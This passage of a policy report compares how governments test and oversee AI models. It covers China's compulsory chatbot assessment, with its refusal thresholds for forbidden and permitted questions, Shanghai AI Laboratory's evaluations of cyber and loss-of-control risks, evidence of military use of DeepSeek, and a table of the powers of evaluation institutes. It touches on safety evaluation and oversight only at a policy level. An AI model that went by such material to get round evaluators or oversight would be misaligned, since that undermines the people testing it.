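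The EU has also started with law on research data. Its health-data regulation will require hospitals and other holders of health records to make them available for approved research, including training AI. Researchers will work in secure systems and may take out only anonymous results. Patients can opt out. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but most of the rules on research use start in March 2029. A smaller programme, RAISE, began in late 2025 with about €107 million to bring together computing, data and researchers for AI in science.

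### Testing before release in China

China is the only one of these governments that requires a test before the public can use a chatbot. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The developer tests the model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run its own tests before national officials decide.

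A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a similar national standard, required developers to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a model that refused everything would fail.

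The risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. Most of the test therefore concerns what a chatbot says, and a model could pass without being tested on whether it can break into a network. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It publishes their names but not their scores. Military laboratories and companies that use a model only internally don't need to file.

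State-backed laboratories do some of the work on more dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, like the American national laboratories, both develops and tests AI. Its own models include some for science, and it has published evaluations of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Its findings don't appear to bind developers.

China's National Data Administration counted more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets by mid-2025, totalling over 400 petabytes. That is more than twice the size of NASA's mission archive, but size is a poor indicator of how well the data is documented.

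### What is known about Chinese military use

Most of the public evidence on how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses language models comes from tenders, patents and research papers. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations. Reuters reported that October that its own review had found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen model. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek.

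A tender shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked. Some uses are mundane, and PLA hospitals were among the early users of DeepSeek. The count could be too high if suppliers mention a fashionable model to win contracts, or too low because the PLA keeps sensitive purchases secret and a unit can download an open-weight model without buying anything. The records are good evidence that the Chinese military is interested in DeepSeek, but they don't reliably show how much its operations depend on the model.

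DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that permits almost any use. The Chinese military therefore doesn't need a contract clause permitting any lawful use, and DeepSeek couldn't withdraw the model if it objected to how the military used it.

### France, Asia and the international network

France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, in January 2026. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement, which lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The US government can't cut off a French model running on French computers, and that protection looks more valuable since the June export controls. But Mistral's models have generally been less capable than the best American ones. This may hardly matter for translating documents or searching records, but it could matter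 a great deal for finding software vulnerabilities.

France's evaluation institute, INESIA, coordinates existing public bodies and has no new legal powers. Japan's institute, set up in 2024, mainly produces guidance and evaluation methods, and Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation instead of fines. Singapore designated an existing university research centre, started in 2022 with S$50 million, as its institute. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. Most of these institutes' published work covers methods, languages and ordinary applications, which don't require access to models months before their release.

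An international network of institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its members have run several joint tests. One test, in ten languages, found that models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English and that people still had to check the software that scored the answers. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cyber abilities. The exercises used models that were already public, so they are more useful for improving testing methods than for warning about new models.

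### Compulsion, capacity and openness

| Body | Legal power over developers | Budget | Access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | None | About $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Reports on Chinese models, but apparently none in 2026 on the leading American ones |
| AISI, United Kingdom | None | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026 | Voluntary | Combined results, and reports on some named models |
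| AI Office, European Union | Can demand information and access, restrict models and fine developers | No separate figure for testing; about 125 staff in 2025 | No general right | Enforcement is too recent to judge |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can keep a service from the public | Not public | Compulsory for most public chatbots | Names of registered services, without scores |
| Singapore's institute | None | S$50 million at the start of its host centre | By agreement | Methods and joint tests |

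Legal power has so far mattered less than the quality of the evaluators. AISI had Mythos Preview in April without any legal right to it, while ENISA waited until September for a Mythos model. Developers benefit from showing a model to testers who can find its faults, and AISI had spent over two years getting good at that. But Britain's access also depended on the White House. A legal duty to provide access would at least have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the White House's request, though an American export control would still override that duty in practice.

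China's example shows that a government can make every developer take a test and still learn little about the most dangerous abilities. The AI Office has broad enough powers to examine those abilities, but it will need more specialists to do so regularly. Adding another 50 good evaluators should take priority over raising fines.

Governments also seem more willing to publish findings about other countries' companies than about their own. CAISI does this for Chinese models and AISI for American ones, and the British assessment of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities is currently the only government one available to American readers. A foreign evaluator has no domestic company to protect, though AISI has to stay on good terms with the developers it criticises. Allies could therefore test one another's models and agree in advance that each may publish its findings.
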